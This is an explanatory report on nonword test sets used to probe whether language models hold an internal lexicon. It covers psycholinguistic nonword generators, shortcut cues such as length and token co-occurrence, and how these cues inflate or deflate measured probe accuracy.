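# Nonword test sets for probing language models, and how their design changes measured separability

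## What a word and nonword test measures

A nonword is a string of letters or sounds that is not a word of a given language, whether or not it looks like one. "Misk" and "nrug" are both nonwords of English. Psychologists have used nonwords for decades to study how people recognize words, and researchers also use them to study language models, the systems behind AI chatbots. Before a model processes text, software cuts it into pieces, many of them shorter than a word. Researchers want to know whether the model then treats the pieces of "unhappiness" as one unit, as if it had a dictionary with an entry for that word but none for "misk".

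Researchers feed a language model real words and nonwords, record its internal states, and train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell the two groups apart. Separability is how well the probe does this on strings outside its training data, and it depends on how the nonwords were made. *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) ran the same kind of probe on its own nonwords and on items from the ARC Nonword Database, a collection that psychologists designed to resemble English words. The probe separated the ARC items from real words more easily, which seems odd because nonwords that resemble words should be harder to pick out. Experiments on people showed the same dependence on the choice of nonwords long before anyone probed a language model.

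### Lexical decision in people

In a lexical decision task, a person sees a string of letters and presses one key if it is a word and another if it is not. *The English Lexicon Project* (Balota, Yap and colleagues, 2007) collected such decisions from 816 people at six American universities, on 40,481 words and as many nonwords. The researchers made the nonwords by changing one or two letters in real words. Participants had four seconds to respond to each string. They took 788 milliseconds on average and got 14.4% of their responses wrong, so even native speakers fall well short of a perfect score on a large and varied list.

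Psychologists mostly use these experiments to study the words, for instance to measure how much faster people recognize a common word than a rare one. The nonwords give participants something to reject. But participants only have to tell the two groups apart, so how closely they must read each string depends on what the nonwords look like.

Some nonwords break a language's phonotactics, the regularities governing which sounds may follow which. English lets a word begin with "fl" but not with "nr", so a reader can reject "nrug" on sight. A nonword that follows the language's spelling and sound patterns, such as "misk", is a pseudoword. *Pseudowords as probes* (Chen, Loca and colleagues, 2026) uses the term similarly, for strings that fit a language's spelling patterns but have no conventional meaning. Pseudohomophones, such as "durt", are harder to reject, at least in principle, because they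 sound like real words when read aloud and differ from them only in spelling. Nonwords can also contain real morphemes, the smallest meaningful parts of words. "Unmiskness", for example, combines the morphemes "un-" and "-ness" with the made-up stem "misk". Researchers take nonwords from collections such as the ARC database, generate them with programs such as Wuggy, or make their own.

Gibbs and Van Orden (1998), in *Pathway selection's utility for control of word recognition*, showed that the choice of nonwords affects even the responses to real words. People recognized words fastest when the nonwords in the list were illegal letter strings, more slowly when they were legal, and most slowly when they were pseudohomophones, which sound like real words. The natural interpretation is that people check each word only as carefully as the list requires. A plausible spelling would be enough to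 identify a word among illegal strings, but pseudohomophones also have plausible spellings and familiar sounds, so readers would have to check the exact letters against memory.

A much cruder cue, string length, could also make the task easier. Suppose the nonwords in a list are on average one letter shorter than the words. A participant who leans toward "nonword" for short strings will then be right more often than chance, without recognizing any words. Length is then a shortcut, which is a cue that predicts the right answer in a particular test set but isn't the knowledge the researchers want to measure.

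Balota and colleagues count the influence of the other items in a list among the main limitations of research on word recognition. They warn that these items can change the size of an effect and even its direction. They cite a 1997 review of conflicting results on one much-studied variable, the number of real words that differ from a string by one letter. The review attributed the conflict largely to whether experimenters had used legal nonwords like "flirp" or illegal ones like "flpri".

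Stefanova and Scheepers (2025), in *Wawk on the wild side*, produced such a reversal without changing the nonwords. They used 50 pseudohomophones, 50 pronounceable nonwords that sound like no English word, and 50 unpronounceable strings, all matched for length, letter-pair frequency, and number of similar-looking words. One group of 48 people judged these nonwords mixed with rare words, which occur about three times per million words of text. Another group of 48 judged the same nonwords mixed with common words, which occur about 41 times per million.

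| Nonword type | Example | Time to reject, among rare words | Time to reject, among common words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudohomophone | wawk | 824 ms | 871 ms |
| Pronounceable, sounds like no word | flis | 855 ms | 735 ms |
| Unpronounceable | nrug | 739 ms | 639 ms |

Strings like "nrug" were easiest in both experiments, but strings like "wawk" were easier than strings like "flis" among rare words and harder among common ones. Stefanova and Scheepers suggest that, among rare words, "wawk" quickly reminds readers of "walk" and they then notice the misspelling, while "flis" starts a long, fruitless search for a match. In a list that includes "gawk" and "quay", "flis" could be a real word the reader has never seen, but among common words this is much less of a concern. The common words matched the nonwords only in length, so spelling cues may also have helped readers in the second experiment.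 The results still cast doubt on calling any single string a "hard nonword", because difficulty depends on both the words and the nonwords, and anyone building a test for a language model chooses both.

### From spelling to probe output

A language model has no key presses or response times to record, so researchers look for the distinction between words and nonwords in its internal numbers. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are units from a fixed list that it compiled from frequent letter sequences. Kaplan and colleagues give "un", "h" and "appiness" as one possible split of "unhappiness". The cuts follow frequency, not meaning, so neither "happy" nor "-ness" is a separate token here. Chen and colleagues found similar splits in GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which keeps "glass" whole but cuts "glitter" into "gl" and "itter", and "glisten" into "g" and "listen".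 Nonwords are usually cut into several tokens because strings that hardly ever occur are not on the list. Some of the pieces may still be meaningful. The Italian pseudoword "mesetta" splits into "mes" and "etta", and the second piece is a real Italian diminutive.

The model replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Llama2-7B, the model in the main experiments of Kaplan and colleagues, has 32 layers and uses 4,096 numbers per vector. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. "Unhappiness" is split into three tokens, so it yields 96 hidden states across the 32 layers. Within each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feedforward network transforms the result. Because information flows only from left to right, the hidden state for "h" can reflect "un" but not "appiness". The last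 token is therefore the first place where the whole word could be represented, and researchers usually look there.

Before the first layer, the token "appiness" has the same vector whether it ends a word or a nonword. Any difference that depends on the whole string has to arise later, as the model combines the pieces, and there is good evidence that it does combine them. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, took words that Llama2-7B normally receives as one token and split them in two. "Poor" became "po" and "or", and "error" became "err" and "or". They then copied a single attention output, at the second token in an early layer, from the run on "poor" into the run on "error". Near the end of the network, the hidden state in the altered run resembled the model's normal state for "poor". Across thousands of such pairs, copying this output closed 53% of the gap between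 the two outcomes. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) reports that when models received text split into single characters, between 51.1% and 96.8% of the original tokens could be recovered from the hidden states, depending on the model and the dataset.

These experiments show that models rebuild words that appear often in their training data. They leave open whether the resulting representation of "unhappiness" differs in kind from the one a model builds from the pieces of a nonword, which is what the probe tests.

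Kaplan and colleagues used a simple probe, a nearest-neighbor classifier. They started with 10,000 words and 10,000 nonwords and set aside a fifth of the items for testing. The probe stores the last-token hidden states of the other four fifths, along with their labels. To classify the test item "unhappiness", it computes the straight-line distance between that word's hidden state and every stored one (the square root of the summed squared differences over all 4,096 numbers). It then finds the four closest and takes a vote. If three of the four belong to words, the output is "word". The researchers repeated this at every layer, which gives a curve showing at which layers the probe can separate words from nonwords. The test items have to be held out because a stored item would be at distance zero from itself, and the probe would only be looking up the answer.

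Other probes look for a direction. Average the hidden states of all the training words, average those of all the training nonwords, and subtract:

d = (μ_word − μ_nonword) / ‖μ_word − μ_nonword‖

The division only sets the length of d to one. A test item's score is the projection of its hidden state onto d, and a higher score means the item is more word-like. Busigin and Pinter built a probe of this form for a related question, whether the model would successfully rebuild a word from its pieces.

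Accuracy is the share of test items that the probe classifies correctly. With equal numbers of words and nonwords, chance accuracy is 50%. In a set with four words to every nonword, a probe that always answered "word" would reach 80%. Accuracy also depends on the cutoff score above which the probe answers "word". Suppose three words score 5, 4 and 2, and two nonwords score 3 and 1. A cutoff of 3.5 classifies four of the five correctly, and a cutoff of 2.5 only three. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't require a cutoff. It is the probability that a randomly chosen word scores higher than a randomly chosen nonword. In this example, the word scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1, whatever the ratio of words to nonwords.

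The probe in Busigin and Pinter scored 0.94 on isolated words and 0.97 on words in sentences. When they shuffled the labels at random, the score fell to between 0.49 and 0.52. This check is useful because a probe with thousands of numbers as input might find a pattern even in random labels. But it can't show whether the probe relies on a shortcut. If all the nonwords in a set were too short, shuffling would break the labels' link with both length and wordhood, so the score would drop to chance whichever one the probe had used.

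### Inflation and deflation

*How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models* (2026) cautiously states the standard interpretation that performance above chance suggests the hidden states encode information relevant to the property in question. That information can include length if the set's nonwords are shorter than its words. Inferring knowledge of words from high separability is sound only if nothing else in the set predicts the label.

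Probes are more prone to shortcuts than people are. Participants in a lexical decision task are asked whether each string is a word, although they may start using a shortcut. A probe is trained only on labels, so it can use any feature that predicts them. Psychologists can also detect a shortcut from response times, for example when everyone suddenly speeds up. A shortcut raises a probe's score, and the score alone doesn't show whether the probe used one.

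In this report, a score is inflated when a shortcut has raised it. *Structured but Silent* (2026) gives an idea of how large the effect can be, though its experiment did not involve nonwords. Its probes used hidden states to predict which capabilities a written request would call for, and on the main test the probe for Llama 3.1 8B got all the labels right for 94% of requests. A classifier given only short word sequences from the text scored 86%. On 220 requests whose wording pointed to the wrong answer, the probe dropped to 60% and the text classifier to 36%. The new requests may also have been harder, which would explain some of the drop. But the probe still did much better than the text classifier, so the hidden states contained real information even though the probe's original score was inflated. Inflation can be more severe in a word test. In *Prosodic Structure as a Critical Component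 in Phonemic Language Modelling* (2026), small models that had to prefer a word to a nonword scored near or below chance when the nonword had the more typical sound sequence.

Using nonwords that people find difficult may not guard against inflation, because strings that confuse people need not confuse a model. A reader may be misled by "durt" because it sounds like "dirt", but a model that receives only tokens may not be. In an experiment that Gatti and colleagues published in 2024, Italian speakers chose which of two pseudowords was closer in meaning to a real word. Chen and colleagues gave the same choices to five language models from 2024 and 2025. The models agreed with individual participants between 48.5% and 58.8% of the time, where chance is 50%, and only one result was reliably above chance. A far simpler program that represents strings by their overlapping letter sequences agreed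 66.3% of the time. The task concerned meaning, so it bears only indirectly on whether a string is a word, but it suggests that people and models do not pick up the same cues within an unfamiliar string.

Scores can also be too low when items are mislabeled or unfairly hard. Kaplan and colleagues drew their words from a corpus of Project Gutenberg books, and the probe errors they list include "killy", which was labeled a word but which the probe classified as a nonword. Few English speakers would agree with the label. The probe also rejected the word "Unitarianism" and accepted the nonword "nonwith", and both of these look like real mistakes. If one label in twenty were wrong, a probe that classified every item correctly would score 95%.

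Both errors can affect the same test. Kaplan and colleagues report a best accuracy of 89%. In principle, that could come from a model with a nearly complete lexicon and a test with some wrong labels, or from a model with a patchy lexicon and a helpful cue in the tokens. Distinguishing between these explanations requires checking how the strings were produced.

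## How nonwords are generated

Psychologists built most of the tools for making nonwords with human readers in mind. Each tool matches some properties of real words but doesn't control the rest, and any uncontrolled property can become a shortcut for telling nonwords from real words.

### Changing a letter or two

The simplest method is to replace a letter in a real word. For example, changing the "l" in "milk" to "s" gives "misk". Balota and colleagues made the nonwords of the English Lexicon Project this way. The method requires little more than a dictionary, to check that the result isn't another word, and it pairs every nonword with a real word.

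A word and its nonword partner have the same length and share most of their spelling. Replacing one letter changes at most two pairs of adjacent letters and three triples, so a nine-letter word keeps at least six of its eight pairs and four of its seven triples. Prefixes and suffixes also stay intact unless the replaced letter falls inside one. But the procedure can produce unpronounceable strings, which the experimenter has to remove. For example, replacing the "i" in "milk" with "t" gives "mtlk".

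Longer words cause a different problem, because readers can often tell which word a nonword came from. *UniPseudo* (New, Bourgin and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "addomen", from "abdomen". "Misk" differs from "milk" by one letter, but it is just as close to "disk", "risk", "mask", "musk", "mink", "mist" and "miss", so readers can't tell that it came from "milk". "Fandament" also differs from "fundament" by one letter, but no other English word is as close. New and colleagues cite two studies, from 2005 and 2015, in which the frequency of the source word influenced how quickly people responded to the nonword, evidently because they were reacting to both.

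A language model may be in a similar position, because its training text contains many misspellings. It could process "fandament" as a misspelled "fundament", and a probe with only two labels cannot represent that.

### The ARC Nonword Database

The ARC database starts from sounds instead of existing words. Rastle, Harrington and Coltheart (2002), in *358,534 Nonwords*, modeled which sounds and spellings can make up a one-syllable word in Australian English and Standard Southern British English. They used the model to build an online collection of 358,534 one-syllable nonwords, of which 48,534 are pseudohomophones.

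New and colleagues describe a two-step construction. First, phonotactic rules combined phonemes, the individual sounds of a language, into possible syllables. A second set of rules then converted the sounds into letters. English often allows several spellings of the same sound (an opening "f" sound can be written "f" or "ph"), so one syllable can produce several written items. Pseudohomophones such as "durt" arise when the rules give a real word's sounds a new spelling.

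Because the items began as sounds, the database can supply a pronunciation for each one, written in a code of 42 symbols, one for each phoneme. *"splink" is happy and "phrouth" is scary* (2022), a study of the emotions that people associate with nonsense words, used these pronunciations to analyze 272 items sound by sound.

But a reader might choose a pronunciation other than the listed one. *Why is nonword reading so variable in adult skilled readers?* draws on an earlier experiment in which two computer models of reading aloud gave different responses to 412 of 1,475 ARC items (28%). Whether a nonword is a pseudohomophone can also depend on the reader's accent. "Chork", for example, sounds like "chalk" in London but not in most of the United States.

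Users of the database don't generate anything. They set upper and lower limits on the properties they care about and receive a list of the items that qualify. Bretherton-Furness, Ward and Saddy (2016), in *Creating a Non-Word List*, describe the options. The basic ones are:

- the number of letters and the number of phonemes
- the number of neighbors, which are real words one letter away, and how common those neighbors are
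- the frequency of the item's letter pairs and triples, either at the same position in the word or anywhere in it

Users can count every dictionary word once when tallying letter sequences, or give common words more weight. Other settings concern the syllable's "body", which is the vowel and whatever follows it. The nonword "fint" shares the body "int" with "mint" and "pint". If a reader pronounces "fint" to rhyme with "mint", then "mint" is a body friend and "pint" a body enemy. Users can also restrict the list to items whose opening consonants or bodies occur in real words, or to items with only legal letter pairs.

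These restrictions are optional, so two researchers who both report using "ARC nonwords" may have quite different lists. The 1,475 items in the reading experiment were chosen to exclude letter pairs that never occur in English words and phoneme sequences that are illegal or occur in very few English words. Items selected without such limits may not meet the same standard.

Accounts of the database differ on whether its items can have more than one morpheme. New and colleagues write that its rules create potential monomorphemic words, which have a single morpheme. Bretherton-Furness and colleagues, who used the database to build their own list, report that users can ask for only monomorphemic syllables, only polymorphemic syllables, or morphologically ambiguous ones. The abstract by Rastle and colleagues mentions constraints on sound and spelling but not on morphemes. The list of options is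 the more specific evidence, and its polymorphemic option suggests that the collection includes items with more than one apparent morpheme unless the user excludes them.

ARC nonwords have one syllable, so they can't contain longer suffixes like "-ness", which are common in English. They may contain a few kinds of suffix that add no syllable. For example, "misks" looks like a plural and "plimmed" like a past tense. A nonword might be ambiguous if it ends in the sounds shared by "tax" and "tacks", because only "tacks" contains a plural ending.

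The restriction to single syllables also limits which words a researcher can fairly compare with the items. If the words have two or three syllables, syllable count alone will predict the label. Bretherton-Furness and colleagues needed nonwords to match the names of 226 pictured objects. ARC could match only the 121 names with one syllable, so they used Wuggy for the other 105. They also had to pick the ARC items by hand, because they needed particular sounds at particular positions and the database has no setting for that.

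In their finished list, they counted 754 pairs of adjacent sounds in the words and 754 in the nonwords, and found no significant difference in how often the pairs occurred (p = 0.90). They warn that this holds only for the complete list, and that anyone who leaves out items must count again. The warning also applies to probing experiments, which routinely divide their items into training and test sets, because a balance across the whole list doesn't guarantee one within each set.

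### Random strings and rejection

WordGen, which Duyck and colleagues released in 2004, generates strings in Dutch, English, French and German with properties the user requests, such as the number of letters, the number of neighbors, and the frequency of letter pairs. According to New and colleagues, the program joins random letters, checks that the result isn't in a dictionary, and then checks that it has the requested properties. If any check fails, the program discards the string and starts again.

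This approach becomes slow when the conditions are strict. There are about 457,000 possible four-letter strings (26⁴) and about 209 billion eight-letter strings (26⁸), and most of them look nothing like English. If a fraction p of random strings satisfies every condition, the program needs 1/p attempts on average to find one. If one string in ten thousand is suitable, a list of 100 nonwords would take about a million attempts.

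WordGen leaves to chance any property the user doesn't specify. A user who sets only the length will mostly get strings like "xqbt". Adding a condition on letter pairs helps, but if the condition is on their total frequency, a string can still pass when one very common pair makes up for an impossible one. New and colleagues note that researchers unused to working with such statistics may struggle to find settings that produce good pseudowords. One set of output is therefore weak evidence about WordGen in general, and a paper that uses WordGen needs to report the settings.

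### Wuggy

Keuleers and Brysbaert released Wuggy in 2010. It takes a real word as a template and looks for nonwords with a similar structure. Unlike ARC, it can handle words of several syllables. The first version covered Basque, Dutch, English, French, German, Serbian and Spanish, and later versions added Italian, Polish, Turkish and Vietnamese.

Wuggy works with parts of syllables. A syllable has an onset (the consonants before the vowel), a nucleus (the vowel) and a coda (the consonants after it), and the onset and coda can each be empty. "Milk" divides into "m", "i" and "lk". Wuggy divides every word in a dictionary this way and records which parts follow which at each position. These form a chain, with links such as "m" to "i" and "i" to "lk", and each link has a frequency, the number of dictionary words that contain it. Any path through the chain gives a possible string, and because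 every link comes from a real word, the chain can't produce a string like "mtlk".

By default, Wuggy keeps two of the three parts, changes the third, and preserves the number of letters in each. For "milk", one option is to keep "m" and "i" and look for another two-letter coda. The program then compares link frequencies. In everyday vocabulary, "i" is followed by "lk" in a few one-syllable words, such as "milk" and "silk". About as many have "sk" after the "i" ("disk", "risk", "brisk", "whisk"), and a similar number have "rl" ("girl", "swirl", "twirl", "whirl"). "Misk" and "mirl" are therefore both close matches for "milk".

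The coda "ng" is a much worse match, because "i" leads to "ng" in nearly twenty common one-syllable words, among them "king", "ring" and "string". Wuggy may still accept it later in the search. At first, the frequency of every link in the new string must be within two of the frequency of the corresponding link in the template. If the program needs more candidates, it widens this limit to four, then eight, then sixteen, so links that were too common or too rare may then qualify. The first candidates therefore tend to match the template best. Wuggy is also faster than a program like WordGen because it only follows paths that exist in the chain, rather than generating billions of random strings and discarding them.

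The number of changes grows with the number of syllables. "Fundament" has three syllables and so nine parts, and Wuggy changes three of them. One possible result is "sundolent", which is much harder to trace to "fundament" than "fandament" is.

Although Wuggy has no information about morphemes, its frequency search tends to leave common prefixes and suffixes unchanged, and this side effect matters for probing. For example, "kindness" divides into "k", "i", "nd", "n", "e" and "ss". The links in the second syllable are very common at that position because so many words end in "-ness". If Wuggy replaced the final "ss" with "ck", the link from "e" to the coda would become far rarer, and the string would fail the test until the window was very wide. The links in "kind" are less common, and many alternatives have similar frequencies. It is therefore easiest to change two of the six parts by changing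 both in the first syllable, which could give "miskness". The search tends to keep a common prefix such as "un-" for the same reason.

New and colleagues complain that Wuggy doesn't reliably preserve grammatical endings. French present participles end in "-ant", but a researcher who gives Wuggy only participles will get some nonwords without that ending, because the program draws replacement parts from all French words. This is compatible with the seemingly opposite complaint above, because a frequent ending is more likely to survive, but Wuggy can still replace it when it has to widen its search window.

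Wuggy also reports several properties that it doesn't match by default. One is the number of real words that a single insertion, deletion or substitution would turn the nonword into. Researchers who care about such properties have to filter the candidates themselves. For example, *Words that make SENSE* (2026), a study of the sensory associations of invented words, started from 63,975 English words and used Wuggy to generate ten candidates for each. The study then excluded every candidate that was within one edit of a word in a 306,128-word dictionary, shared a stem with one, or sounded like one.

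That filter makes sense if the aim is to obtain strings that don't remind people of any particular word, but in a test of word knowledge it could create a new shortcut. Many real words are one edit away from another real word, but none of the filtered nonwords would be. A probe could then do well by detecting whether a string has close neighbors among real words.

Wuggy also matches only adjacent parts of a word. *Prosodic Structure as a Critical Component in Phonemic Language Modelling* points out that it controls pairs of sounds but not triples, and the imbalance in triples can be large enough to matter.

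### Letter chains from a chosen word list

New and colleagues' generator, UniPseudo, also builds strings from a chain, but its links are short letter sequences and the user supplies the words. An early version was online by 2012. The user chooses a length, such as six letters, and pastes in a list of words of that length. The developers recommend at least 100 words and preferably many more. One of their examples uses 877 French nouns.

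The program records every triple of letters in the list together with its position. A six-letter word has four triples, starting at the first, second, third and fourth letters. To build a new string, the program draws a triple from those in first position, with triples that occur in more words more likely to be drawn. It then draws again from the second-position triples that begin with the last two letters of the first one, and continues in this way until the string is complete.

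The French pseudoword "tensus" shows the steps. The program took "ten" from "tennis", "ens" from "pensée", "nsu" from "consul" and "sus" from "dessus", each from the same position in the source word as in the new one. The probability of producing this string is

P(tensus) = P₁(ten) × P₂(s | en) × P₃(u | ns) × P₄(s | su)

where the subscripts give the position of the triple. If 20 words in the list had "en" as their second and third letters, and 5 of them continued with "s", the second factor would be 5/20, or 0.25.

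With this procedure, each three-letter sequence is expected to appear at every position exactly as often in the output as in the input list, and the same is true of pairs and single letters. The frequencies of longer sequences can differ, because the program looks back only two letters when it chooses the next one. It has no rules for syllables or stems, so it reproduces them only to the extent that short letter sequences determine them.

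The input list determines much about the nonwords UniPseudo generates. If the user supplies only French present participles, all the output will end in "-ant". The user can also supply pronunciations instead of spellings, with one character per sound, and the program will chain sounds rather than letters. Ready-made word lists are available for 64 languages, and users can supply their own for any other language with an alphabetic or syllabic script.

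A chain can also produce a real word. The published examples include twenty English "pseudoverbs" ending in "-ed". Most, such as "beaped" and "fenned", are plausible inventions, but "yelped" and "railed" are ordinary English words and would be mislabeled in a probing experiment. The risk is greatest for short strings. For words of three to five letters, New and colleagues recommend using pairs instead of triples, because triples give results too similar to existing words.

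They also advise users to generate three times as many strings as they need and pick the best by hand. Hand selection can catch words like "yelped", but it introduces a new source of bias, since the person choosing may favor a certain kind of string. They suggest going through the randomly ordered list and accepting about one string in three along the way.

### Comparing the generators

New and colleagues compared UniPseudo with Wuggy and with CGCA, a 2020 generator that also chains letter sequences but distinguishes only the beginning, middle and end of a word. The main test used 2,400 eight-letter French words and 2,400 pseudowords from each program. They ran Wuggy with its default settings and took one candidate per word.

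They measured how easily the LD1NN algorithm could tell the words from the pseudowords by spelling alone. For each string in a shuffled list, the algorithm finds the most similar earlier strings by edit distance and calculates how many of them were words. This closely resembles the nearest-neighbor probe of Kaplan and colleagues, but uses spelling instead of hidden states. LD1NN has no dictionary, so any success must come from the way the strings were made.

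LD1NN got better at recognizing words and pseudowords over the course of the CGCA and Wuggy lists, but not the UniPseudo list. In a second test with 1,800 French dictionary forms (no plurals or other inflected forms), it again distinguished words from pseudowords for CGCA (z = 6.7) and Wuggy (z = 9.4) but not for UniPseudo (z = 0.1, p = 0.92). The ranking was similar for English lists, though the gap between Wuggy and UniPseudo was smaller.

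The researchers also compared the letter sequences in the main French test. Two of them then searched the first 100 pseudowords from each program by hand for prefixes and suffixes, and counted how many strings were one character away from a real word.

| French eight-letter strings | Real words | UniPseudo | CGCA | Wuggy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average frequency of letter pairs | 5,884 | 5,844 | 5,301 | 5,460 |
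| Average frequency of letter triples | 974 | 943 | 832 | 789 |
| Real root plus affix, per 100 | not counted | 19 | 11 | 7 |
| Invented root plus affix, per 100 | not counted | 51 | 52 | 52 |
| One character from a real word, per 100 | 70 | 32 | 13 | 6 |

The frequencies of letter pairs and triples are consistent with what each program controls. Letter pairs in Wuggy's nonwords are 7% less frequent than those in real words, and letter triples are 19% less frequent. For UniPseudo, both frequencies are close to those of real words, and the differences were not statistically significant.

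Of the 100 Wuggy strings, 59 contained affixes, which fits the tendency of Wuggy's search to preserve them. But the researchers didn't count affixes in the source words, so we can't tell from this figure what proportion survived. They take UniPseudo's larger number of real roots with affixes as a sign that its output is more word-like. This is useful for a probe but also creates a problem, since a real root with a real affix may be an unrecorded word, and then its correct label is unclear.

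The last row shows a strong cue in all three lists. A classifier could label a string a word if it is one character away from another real word, and a nonword otherwise. On the Wuggy list, it would get 70% of the words and 94% of the pseudowords right, an average of 82%. Its average would be about 79% on the CGCA list and 69% on the UniPseudo list. These figures come from only 100 strings per group in one language. The classifier also needs a dictionary to find the neighbors, but a language model has been trained on enough text to have something like one, so a probe might be able to exploit the same difference. With single-letter substitution, having a neighbor would instead suggest a nonword, because every nonword has at least one neighbor, its source.

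UniPseudo also did worse on English dictionary forms than its overall ranking suggests, because its letter pairs and triples were significantly more frequent than those of the real words (p ≤ 0.001 on all four measures). A person might find such strings especially convincing, but a probe can tell them from real words by learning only that unusually typical spelling indicates a nonword.

The comparison comes from UniPseudo's developers, and a researcher who picked the best of ten Wuggy candidates might do better than the defaults. It also leaves out ARC and WordGen, so it can't rank all the tools. Still, the direct measurements of letter sequences match what one would expect from the algorithms, which makes the difference between Wuggy and UniPseudo in French fairly convincing.

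### Matching after generation

Researchers can also generate many candidates first and match them to real words afterward. *Prosodic Structure as a Critical Component in Phonemic Language Modelling* does this for small models that learn from sounds. It generates five times as many candidates as it needs for its standard categories, converts them to phonemes with the same software that prepared the models' training text, and removes any that coincide with real words. It then scores how typical each remaining candidate's sound sequence is and pairs each real word with the closest-scoring candidate that has the same number of sounds, provided that the two scores differ by no more than 2.0.

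This approach makes the controlled properties explicit, and a researcher can add others to the matching step. Each added condition leaves fewer qualifying candidates, so the researcher has to generate many more than the test set will use. The approach also matches only the properties that the researcher has thought to measure.

The psychologists' tools operate on letters, sounds or syllables. Their most obvious omission for work on language models is that none of them checks how a tokenizer will split the result. Nonwords usually take more tokens than words, so the number of tokens could reveal which items are nonwords, even in a list that psychologists would consider well matched. For their main test, Kaplan and colleagues instead made nonwords by recombining the tokens of real words.

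The table below shows what each method controls. "Selectable" means the user can set limits on the property, and "via list" means it follows from the words the user supplies. The entries for Wuggy assume the default settings, and those for UniPseudo assume chains of triples.

| Property | Letter substitution | ARC | WordGen | Wuggy | UniPseudo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length in letters | Same as source | Selectable | Selectable | Same as source | Fixed by user |
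| Syllables | Usually kept | Always one | Free | Same as source | Partly, via list |
| Letter pairs | Mostly kept | Selectable | Selectable | Roughly matched through syllable parts | Matched on average |
| Letter triples | Mostly kept | Selectable | Free | Free | Matched on average |
| Neighbors | At least one after a single change | Selectable | Selectable | Reported, not matched | Free |
| Pronunciation | Free | Built from sound rules | Free | Plausible syllable parts | Via list, if it contains sounds |
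| Morphemes | Mostly kept | Selectable, one syllable only | Free | Free, but common affixes often survive | Endings via list |
| Tokens | Free | Free | Free | Free | Free |

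## Nonwords made by shuffling tokens

Kaplan and colleagues (ICLR 2025) made nonwords by recombining the tokens of real words, so that the words and nonwords would consist of the same tokens. The experiment is the first step in their argument that language models have an "inner lexicon", a stock of words larger than the tokenizer's vocabulary.

### Building and probing the set

Llama2's tokenizer splits each of the 10,000 Gutenberg words into two tokens (53%), three (37.3%) or four (9.7%). Frequent words usually have a token of their own, so the sample leans toward rarer words such as "Unitarianism" and leaves out words such as "house" and "water".

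The researchers made the nonwords by shuffling tokens while keeping each one in its usual position. The token "ing" comes from the end of words like "directing", so it can only end a nonword, and "un" can only begin one. Without this rule, the shuffling would produce strings like "ingdirect", which a probe could reject just because "ing" was in the wrong place. The researchers say the nonwords follow the tokens' "positional probabilities", which could mean that each token fills each position exactly as often among the nonwords as among the words, or only about as often.

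Kaplan and colleagues then ran their nearest-neighbor probe on Llama2-7B. They report using four neighbors in the paper but five on their project page. The difference probably has little effect on the overall curve, but four neighbors can split two against two, and the paper's description of the probe doesn't include a rule for breaking ties.

In the first few layers, the probe did little better than guessing. Its accuracy rose quickly between layers 2 and 6, stayed high through layer 20, and then fell slightly. At its best layer, layer 13, it reached 89%, misclassifying about 440 of the 4,000 test items (a fifth of the 20,000 total). The margin of error from sampling is about one percentage point. Kaplan and colleagues saw a similar late decline in a related experiment, and suggest that the later layers shift from representing the current word to predicting the next token.

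In repeat experiments with three other models, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Yi-6B, accuracy again rose through the early layers, peaked in the middle layers and declined toward the end.

The researchers report that the probe recognized 84% of the real words. If that figure comes from the layer with 89% overall accuracy, and the test set had equal numbers of words and nonwords, the probe classified 94% of the nonwords correctly. It would then have rejected real words more than twice as often as it accepted nonwords (16% versus 6%). Classifying every tie as a nonword would push the errors in this direction, though the model may also not have learned some of the words.

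Kaplan and colleagues favor the second explanation. They found that the rejected words were often rare or complex, like "Unitarianism", and suggest that such words may be missing from the model's internal vocabulary. The accepted nonwords tended to resemble real words. Besides "nonwith", they included "quadruropic", which looks like a technical adjective and recalls "quadruped" and "isotropic". But a probe that detected how familiar a sequence of tokens is would make much the same errors, because the tokens in a rare word rarely occur together and those in a plausible nonword may often do so.

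### A set of four words

To see which cues shuffling removes, suppose a tokenizer cuts "directing", "quickly", "glitter" and "museum" into two tokens each. (A real tokenizer would keep some of these whole.) Shuffling leaves the first tokens in place and moves each second token to a different word.

| Real word | Tokens | Shuffled tokens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| directing | direct + ing | direct + ly | directly |
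| quickly | quick + ly | quick + eum | quickeum |
| glitter | gl + itter | gl + ing | gling |
| museum | mus + eum | mus + itter | musitter |

Leave aside for a moment that "directly" is a real word. Each second token appears once in the word column and once in the shuffled column. If n_word(b) and n_shuffled(b) are the numbers of words and shuffled strings that end in the token b, then

P(word | last token is b) = n_word(b) / (n_word(b) + n_shuffled(b)) = 1/2

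A classifier given only the first token or only the last token can therefore do no better than chance.

A classifier that scores the two tokens separately and adds the scores can't separate the averages either. Suppose it scores a string with first token a and second token b as f(a) + g(b). The four words and the four shuffled strings have the same first tokens (direct, quick, gl and mus) and the same second tokens (ing, ly, itter and eum), so their average scores are equal. Length in letters is a score of this kind, so shuffling also equalizes average length. The spread of lengths can still differ, for instance if long first tokens tend to go with short second tokens in real words.

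This balance accounts for the start of the layer curve. Before the first layer, the vector for "ing" is the same in "directing" and "gling", so the probe can't use it to tell words from nonwords. In the small set, a probe that uses only the nearest neighbor would do worse than chance. If "directing" is the test item, the only stored string that ends in "ing" is "gling", so the probe would classify "directing" as a nonword. The same happens with every other item, so the accuracy is zero. In a set of 10,000 words, "ing" ends hundreds of strings in both classes, and removing one of them hardly changes the balance. Rare endings could still lower the early scores a little, and the near-chance accuracy that Kaplan and colleagues found at the start of the curve is about what a well-balanced set should produce.

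Shuffling removes the cues in individual tokens but cannot balance how the tokens are paired. A list of the four pairs in the second column of the table ("direct + ing" and so on) would be enough to label all eight strings correctly. A language model could have learned these pairs from its training text, where "ing" often follows "direct" but hardly ever follows "gl". The test set therefore still contains a co-occurrence cue, meaning information about how often parts of a string appear together.

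### Accidental words and altered tokens

Shuffling tokens can produce a real word, such as "directly", which would then be labeled a nonword. This is most likely when a stem that accepts many endings is paired with a common ending. For example, if 4% of the words in the sample ended in "ly", "direct" would have a 4% chance of receiving it, and further chances of becoming "directed" or "director".

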